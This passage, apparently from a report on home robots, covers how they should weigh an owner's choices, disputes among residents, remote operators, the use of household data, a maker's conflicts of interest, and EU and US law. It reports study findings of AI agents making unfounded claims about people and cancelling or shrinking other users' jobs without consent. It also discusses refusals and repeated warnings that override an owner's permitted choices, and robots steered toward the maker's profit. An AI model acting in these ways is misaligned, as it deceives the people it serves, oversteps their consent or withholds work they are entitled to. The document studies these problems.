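A third owner has early dementia and skips the tablet because of the coach trip. She understands what the tablet does and has weighed it against her day out. The robot should treat her like the first owner, because she is making the same decision for the same reason. The dementia diagnosis alone should not change the robot's behaviour.

Whether a robot should help its owner give money away depends on what she believes. Suppose she asks it to help her send $20,000 to a man she has never met. In one case, he is a student whose work she has followed for years, and she can easily afford the gift. In the other, he says he is an engineer stranded abroad who needs the money to get home, a common type of fraud. The robot's spending mandate covers neither payment, so it can't send the money itself, but it could fill in the bank's form. It should fill in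 the form for the gift to the student if its owner asks, even if her children would be appalled.

The case of the engineer is closer to that of the cracked rung. She may have full capacity, but she wants to rescue someone who probably doesn't exist. The robot should tell her what looks wrong and suggest that she ring her bank before sending anything. If she still believes him, the robot can decline to fill in the form. She could then send the money herself, and some people would. To prevent that, the robot would have to block her phone or her bank account, and that power would be dangerous in the hands of anyone who wanted to control her.

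With the ladder, refusing may not even make the owner safer. Suppose she has a 2% chance of a serious fall if she climbs alone, and 0.5% if the robot holds the ladder. If the robot refuses to help, she climbs anyway with probability r. Refusing is safer only if

r × 2% < 0.5%

which means that r must be below 25%. If she is 60% likely to go ahead without the robot, her risk is 1.2% when it refuses and 0.5% when it helps. The robot could offer to pick the apples, but if she wants to do that herself, it should hold the ladder. If a rung is cracked, it should show her the crack and fetch another ladder.

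### What a robot can do instead of overriding

A robot that disagrees with its owner has several options short of taking over.

| Response | What it leaves to the owner | When it suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn her | The whole decision | She may not have noticed the danger | She stops listening if every chore comes with a warning |
| Delay | The decision, a little later | She can't undo the act, and waiting does no harm | Repeated delays amount to a refusal |
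| Decline to help | Doing it herself or asking someone else | The robot would be helping to cause serious harm | It stops her completely if she depends on the robot |
| Tell a person she chose in advance | The decision, but less privacy | She is in serious danger and may not be able to handle it | She may start hiding things from the robot |

A robot's warning is meant to make sure the owner understands the danger. Alt suggests that anyone who overrides a robot's refusal should have to acknowledge the specific hazard, and this works well for risks to the owner herself. If she says "I know the third rung is cracked, I'll step over it", she has shown that she understands. If she only says "It'll be fine", the robot could ask once more. After a clear answer it should stop asking, because further warnings would be a way of wearing her down. If the danger is to someone else, her acknowledgement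 should not be enough to override the refusal.

A robot that delays an order should tell its owner when the delay will end. It might ask her to wait until the next day before it helps with a large gift, and then help if she still wants to send the money and the concern about fraud has been resolved. If it finds a new reason to wait each day, it is refusing the order without telling her so.

Telling someone else is the most intrusive of these responses, because she can't take the information back. While she has capacity, she should choose whom the robot may tell and what it may report, and be able to change either. She might want her sister to hear about a fall, or about two missed doses of the heart drug, but not about the wine. Except in an emergency, the robot should tell her before it contacts anyone, so she can explain or deal with the problem first. If she loses capacity, her earlier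 choice of her sister is good evidence of whom she would have wanted involved.

Physical force is harder to justify, but Mill's example of stopping someone from crossing an unsafe bridge suggests one case for it. If an owner steps off the kerb into the path of a cyclist she hasn't seen, the robot may pull her back if it can do so without injuring her. Once she has seen the cyclist and tells it to let go, it should. If she has dementia and sometimes goes out at night, the same reasoning doesn't allow the robot to lock the front door every night. This could deprive her of her liberty, which requires legal authority in England and Wales. The robot can instead wake her carer and walk beside her until they come.

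## Whose judgement counts in a shared home

A robot that accepts vetoes and obeys ordinary orders can still face two people who want opposite things. If the owner tells it to clear the dining table and her husband tells it to leave his papers there, it can't follow the rule "defer to the human" until somebody decides whose judgement counts on which matters.

Paying for the robot gives the owner a good claim to decide how it spends her money. It doesn't entitle her to decide who may film her husband in his dressing gown. A reasonable division might look like this:

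| Person | May see | May order | May forbid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Household settings, her own records and purchases | Shared chores, anything with her own things | Spending her money, remote sessions |
| Another adult who lives there | Household settings, his own records | The same, with his own things | Entry to his room, filming him, remote sessions while he is home |
| Child | What the robot records about her | Help that suits her age | Entry to her room, except in an emergency |
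| Guest | Whether the robot is recording and who is watching | Small favours, such as a glass of water | Touching or filming her |
| Carer | Care information the patient has agreed to share | Care tasks | Anything that endangers the patient |
| Remote operator | Only what the chore requires | Movements for that chore | Continuing a chore that looks unsafe |
| Manufacturer | Fault reports, and video only with consent | Safety updates | Dangerous uses |

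Anyone in the room should also be able to stop the robot's movements, because a missed stop could hurt someone, while an unnecessary one usually wastes only a minute. But stopping the robot should not cancel the chore permanently, or a single command from a teenager could end vacuuming for the whole household.

### Four conflicts

The mildest dispute is over the dining table, which the owner wants cleared and her husband wants left alone. Suppose clearing it is worth 2 to her and −3 to him. A robot that counts only her interests clears the table, while one that adds the two values leaves it alone. Adding seems fairer, but the robot has no common unit for comparing her irritation with his. If she learns that the stronger preference wins, she also has a reason to exaggerate hers.

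Sometimes the robot can satisfy both people. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested robots controlled by AI models in simulated homes. In one episode, Margaret asks the robot to leave her notebook open on the table, and Arthur then asks the robot to pass it to him. To succeed, the robot has to leave the notebook in place, explain the conflict and offer an alternative, such as Arthur reading it where it is. A conflict over papers that cover a table for a month is harder to resolve, and the couple will have to settle it themselves. Until they do, the robot should leave the papers where they are, since it is easier to clear them later than to restore their order.

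A teenager who asks the robot to keep a secret may have failed a maths test or may have swallowed a packet of painkillers. The robot can keep quiet about the test, but it has to get help for the overdose. *LUDIUS* includes a milder secret, a surprise wedding slideshow. When the bride asks about it, the robot fails if it reveals the slideshow, hints at it or lies. Answering "You'd have to ask him" would reveal that there is a secret unless the robot also gave that answer about ordinary matters.

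*Families' Vision of Generative AI Agents for Household Safety* (2025) proposes giving each household agent, such as a tutor or a family therapist, a separate memory. An agent that learned something relevant to safety would ask the teenager before sharing it with another agent. This gives her some control, but doesn't settle what happens if she is in danger and refuses. As with an older owner, the family should agree on exceptions with her in advance.

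If a visitor doesn't want to be filmed, the robot can't just turn off its cameras, because it needs them to walk. It could wait in another room or process the images without storing them. *Designing Robots for Families* (2026) describes a prototype, tried in family homes, that limited how often it took photos and processed images locally where possible. Families helped decide where it could go and had privacy switches. Some participants still found it intrusive, and a guest has less control than they did because nobody gives her the switches. Her host can't consent for her, so the robot should accept her objection directly.

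In the last and most serious conflict, a man buys a robot and uses it to check when his partner leaves the house, who visits and what she says on the phone. 1X advertises on its *NEO* product page that owners can monitor the robot through an app and pilot it from anywhere with a virtual-reality headset. These features are useful to someone who has left the oven on, but they would also let him watch her from his office. Because he is the owner, safeguards that depend on the owner's approval would not protect her.

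If a man uses the robot's cameras to monitor his partner, letting her switch them off helps only if she can do so safely, because he would see that the picture had gone and might punish her. A fixed rule in every robot would protect her better than a setting, since he couldn't blame her for choosing it. The robot could announce any remote viewing aloud in the room and refuse to report one adult's movements or conversations to another. That would inconvenience a daughter checking on her frail father, but he could agree to her monitoring in advance, while he has the capacity to do so. People could still be coerced into consenting, and no design seems able to rule that out.

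### Rules for settling disputes

The simplest rule is that the owner decides. It is quick and predictable, and it suits someone who lives alone, but it lets a controlling partner who owns the robot overrule everyone else in the home. Researchers sometimes build this rule into their systems without discussing it. *COMMET* (2025), a system for handling interruptions to a robot's work, covers the case where another person tries to command the robot in the middle of a task. It uses five earlier cases to predict how "the user" would want the robot to respond, so it treats the second person as an obstacle to the first person's task.

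With role-based permissions, a robot decides whether to accept a request based on the person's role in the home. It might bring a carer the pillbox but refuse to let a child order a games console. This handles most routine requests, but it can't settle a disagreement between two partners with the same role. Roles also overlap and change. A neighbour who becomes a carer for six weeks after an operation should lose access to the pillbox when the six weeks end, but someone has to remember to remove it.

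Letting each person decide about their own things would protect the husband's papers and the teenager's room, and give everyone a say over recordings of themselves. This rule fails with things people share, such as noise and heat. In an example from Kim and colleagues, one resident has a cold and has asked for no air conditioning in the living room, but another is too hot and wants it on. The robot's best response is to offer to cool a different room, if one is available.

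The robot could also ask the group. *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) describes a method in which users say which options they like or dislike and give their reasons. When one person likes an option that another dislikes, the robot uses those reasons to choose. For example, one person's asthma can outweigh another's liking for a smell. However, people who argue well may win more often than they should, and the robot can't ask the group about something that one member wants to keep secret from the others.

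Group decisions are also slow. If each of four people independently answers a question 80% of the time, all four answer only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). A robot that needed everyone's agreement therefore could not do most shared chores. Majority voting would let three people allow the robot to film the fourth, even if the fourth objects.

A combination seems best. People's safety would come first, followed by each person's say over their own body, belongings and recordings. For shared things, the robot would follow whatever the household had agreed, or leave them as they are if there was no agreement. The owner would decide everything else, such as which evening the robot does the laundry. All of this requires the robot to know who is speaking, which is harder in a noisy kitchen than in *LUDIUS*, where the software identifies the speaker.

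### How well models handle several people

*LUDIUS* contains 750 scored episodes across six simulated weeks of home life. The leading models all did worst in the week devoted to conflicts and secrets among several people. GPT-6 Astra, the best model overall, passed 83.5% of the full set and 77% of the episodes in that week. Other recent models from the leading American companies passed 62% to 71% of that week's episodes.

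Across six models, the average pass rate was 87% for recalling people's preferences and history, but 66% for reasoning about what each person knew or believed. A robot using such a model might remember that a gift is hidden in the wardrobe and then mention it to the person it is for.

Real homes would probably be harder in some respects. Kim and colleagues used scripted situations with one right outcome and had a language model play the residents. They also reset the history before each episode to one in which the robot had always behaved correctly, so a secret it revealed in one episode could not cause problems in later ones.

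Telling a model to put privacy first may not be enough. In *RobotValues*, Han, Kim and Jo (2026) showed ten models pictures of household scenes and had them choose between actions that each favoured a different value. Without instructions on which value to prioritise, the models favoured safety and fitting in with people's routines, and seldom chose the actions that protected privacy. Those choices weren't necessarily wrong, since each action was meant to be defensible. But when Han and colleagues told the models to prioritise a value that conflicted with their usual preference, they chose the wrong action 80% of the time on average. Each scene offered about seven actions, so random choices would have been wrong roughly 85% of the time.

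People also differ on what a robot should keep private. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025) reports interviews with residents, relatives and carers. Residents seemed willing to let a robot know about their hobbies and former jobs. The relatives all disliked giving it information about the family, and one carer said it shouldn't discuss family or health in the hallway. Participants also wanted it to keep its conversations with residents confidential. Residents disagreed about how it should enter a room. One wanted it to come in so they could see who was there, and another wanted it to get permission first.

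### One agent for everyone, or one each

Perhaps each person should have their own agent. The husband's assistant could then negotiate with the owner's about the table. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams like this with a single coordinator that served everyone. The study used software agents running on five models, in 77 scenarios across four simulated settings. In every setting, people's requests competed for something limited. Researchers shared a computing budget, programmers shared a release deadline, patients needed urgent appointments at a full clinic, and groups ordered food or booked trips together.

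Groups generally did worse with separate agents, even when the agents could exchange messages. The results for one model, Claude Opus 5, were:

| Setting and measure | One coordinator | Separate agents with messages |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget, share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| Release deadline, share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic, urgent patients booked in time and displaced patients rebooked | 84% | 71% |

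The food and travel bookings are closest to family life. One person in each group made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish, and the coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did. The request was nearly always sent to the agent placing the order, but that agent had it in view only 47% to 67% of the time when it ordered. In more than half of the Claude teams' attempts, an agent made an unfounded claim about somebody. In a home, the husband's agent might tell the owner's agent that he is happy to move his papers when nobody has asked him.

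Much of this can be fixed. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed food and travel attempts with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 then honoured the request in 73% of the reruns, compared with 46% of reruns without the check. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the Opus 5 teams to 95%, above the ordinary coordinator.

The experiment involved no robots or families. Language models helped write the scenarios, and an AI judge labelled unfounded claims, but the researchers didn't check its labels against human judgements. A higher total score can also hide unfairness. In the computing setting, agents from some companies cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without consent several times per run, and groups where this happened usually scored higher.

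For a family, the results favour one shared robot over four competing assistants. But the coordinator had the advantage of seeing everyone's requests at once, and a household robot that did the same would know everyone's secrets. Keeping a separate memory for each person would protect those secrets but remove part of the advantage. Even then, the robot could give a secret away by acting on it, like the one that poured water instead of wine.

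### The remote operator

A remote operator also makes judgements about what happens in the home. Someone guiding NEO through the laundry decides which clothes look delicate, whether to move a letter that is in the way, and what to do about shouting in the next room. In October 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that 1X's staff controlled NEO's every move remotely. By April 2026, the company expected to rely only partly on remote control for the first customers' robots, according to eWeek's *1X's $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026* (2026).

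1X has told journalists that operators can't take over without the owner's approval and that the robot's "ear rings" change colour while an operator is active (Unpublished, *NEO the first 'consumer-ready humanoid robot' will do your chores*, 2025). According to Ynetnews' *NEO*, the company also says that the owner sets the hours in an app and can mark rooms such as bedrooms as no-go zones, and that it will blur anyone who doesn't want to appear.

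Each control has limits. A no-go zone keeps the robot out of the bedroom but doesn't stop it from seeing in through an open door. Blurring hides a face but not the name on a prescription, and the operator still has to see where a toddler is. The coloured rings warn only people who know what they mean. The owner's approval also covers everyone at home, so an operator could see her husband coming out of the shower even if he hadn't agreed to it. 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, has acknowledged that a security breach remains possible (The Jerusalem Post).

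Børnich argues that operators are safer than human cleaners because the company monitors them. Monitoring should deter theft and snooping, but it may also let a second stranger see the home, and cleaners don't usually record what they see. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer regulator, accused the camera company Ring of letting employees and contractors watch customers' private videos. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million. Robot makers could limit the danger by showing each operator only the scheduled chore and letting everyone at home end a session. They could also tell residents who is operating the robot, since *Privacy at Home* (2020) cites research in which the operator's identity affected people's privacy concerns.

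### What happens to the video

Børnich told The Wall Street Journal that people who buy NEO accept a "social contract" in which 1X uses their data to improve the robot. In its FAQ, quoted in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025), 1X promises that it will not sell data from household tasks or use it to build profiles of owners, and that owners can opt out. The company also encrypts the data and lets owners review what they share, according to Jungco's *1X NEO Humanoid Robot Promises Help With Household Chores* (2025).

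The company's formal documents give less detail about the robot. People who pre-order NEO consent to 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025), which deals mainly with the website and covers contact details, payments and cookies, but not video or sound from a robot. It allows 1X to share personal information with advertising partners and the police, and to transfer it if the company is sold or goes bankrupt. It is unclear how much of this would apply to footage from a kitchen. 1X may set further conditions in the Terms of Sale, which it promises in its *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) to show customers at purchase.

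An owner who wants to opt out should do so before the robot starts work. The privacy lawyer Kathleen McGee told TechRadar that training a model on someone's sensitive data is "virtually impossible to completely unwind". She also warned that police or litigants could obtain data that owners believe is private. Apparently only the owner can opt out, although the robot will also film her children and guests.

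### Loyalty to the owner or the maker

The maker's interests can also influence the robot even when no operator is involved. Suppose the owner's shopping mandate allows two brands of coffee. One is worth $0.50 less a bag to her, but its seller pays the robot's maker $1 a bag. A robot that gives her interests and the maker's equal weight buys the worse coffee. At a bag a week, she loses $26 a year and probably never notices, while the maker of 100,000 such robots earns $5.2 million. This is hypothetical for now. A robot could also upsell, for example by mentioning a paid laundry upgrade whenever the basket is full.

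Updates let a maker change a robot after the owner has learned to trust it. Jang and colleagues promise that NEO will gain abilities with every software update. Those could include new habits, such as moving things it used to ask about first. Makers should be able to install safety fixes with little debate, but the people affected should agree before an update lets the robot do more on its own.

Subscribers depend on the maker even more. Jungco reports that they commit to six months of NEO, then extend the plan or return the robot. Someone who relies on it to carry her shopping upstairs would find it hard to refuse a higher price. Buyers keep the machine, though they may still need the company for updates and remote help. A fair contract would warn the owner well before the robot loses any function and let her take her routines and settings to another robot.

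Human agents have a legal duty, set out in section 8.01 of the Restatement of Agency, to act loyally for their principal's benefit in everything connected with the work. A robot can't owe that duty, but a legislature could impose a similar one on its maker. In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog propose barring companies from using people's data, or designing products, in ways that conflict with the interests of those who trusted them. In *AI Loyalty* (2020), Anthony Aguirre and colleagues argue for loyalty in AI systems and want designers to treat conflicts of interest as a design problem from the start.

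In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan and David Pozen object to a related idea, that companies should owe a duty of loyalty to their users. They argue that a company's directors already owe loyalty to its shareholders, and that a vague duty to users could distract lawmakers from stronger measures, such as limits on the business model. A duty to serve the owner's "best interests" could also encourage paternalism by giving the robot's maker a reason to manage her drinking or her savings. In a shared home, perfect loyalty to the owner would suit an owner who wants to control their partner.

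A narrower duty avoids some of these problems. It could require the maker to disclose any payment that depends on the robot's choices, and to keep such payments from affecting those choices. It could also bar the maker from using what the robot learns at home to sell things to the people who live there. These rules would protect everyone in the household, and a court could check compliance with them more easily than it could check loyalty in general.

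### What the law requires

No EU or American law specifies whose orders a home robot must follow. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation exempts purely household activity, so it may do little to stop one resident from using the robot to watch another, though laws on stalking or harassment may apply. The exemption doesn't cover companies, so a maker that collects footage needs a lawful basis for processing images of everyone in it, including guests. The EU's Data Act gives users access to the data their connected products generate, but the "user" is generally whoever owns or rents the product. A woman who owns a robot can therefore request its data more easily than her husband can, though privacy law limits her access to his personal information.

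The EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques that distort people's choices and are likely to cause significant harm, so it would hardly cover manipulation with trivial effects, such as slightly worse coffee. The EU's Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, requires manufacturers to consider foreseeable hazards from behaviour that a machine develops after sale. EU product liability rules for products sold after 9 December 2026 also cover software, so a manufacturer could be liable if a faulty update makes its robot injure someone.

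The United States has no general federal privacy law. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, which could include breaking a promise not to sell household data. Federal law also requires online services to get a parent's consent before knowingly collecting personal information from children under 13. Much else depends on the state. TechRadar counted 20 states with data privacy laws in April 2025, and notes that Sony couldn't sell its Aibo robot dog in Illinois because of the state's biometric data law. In California, recording a confidential conversation generally requires everyone's consent, so the law may support a guest who objects to the robot recording her chat with the owner. In New York, one participant's consent is enough, so the owner's may suffice.
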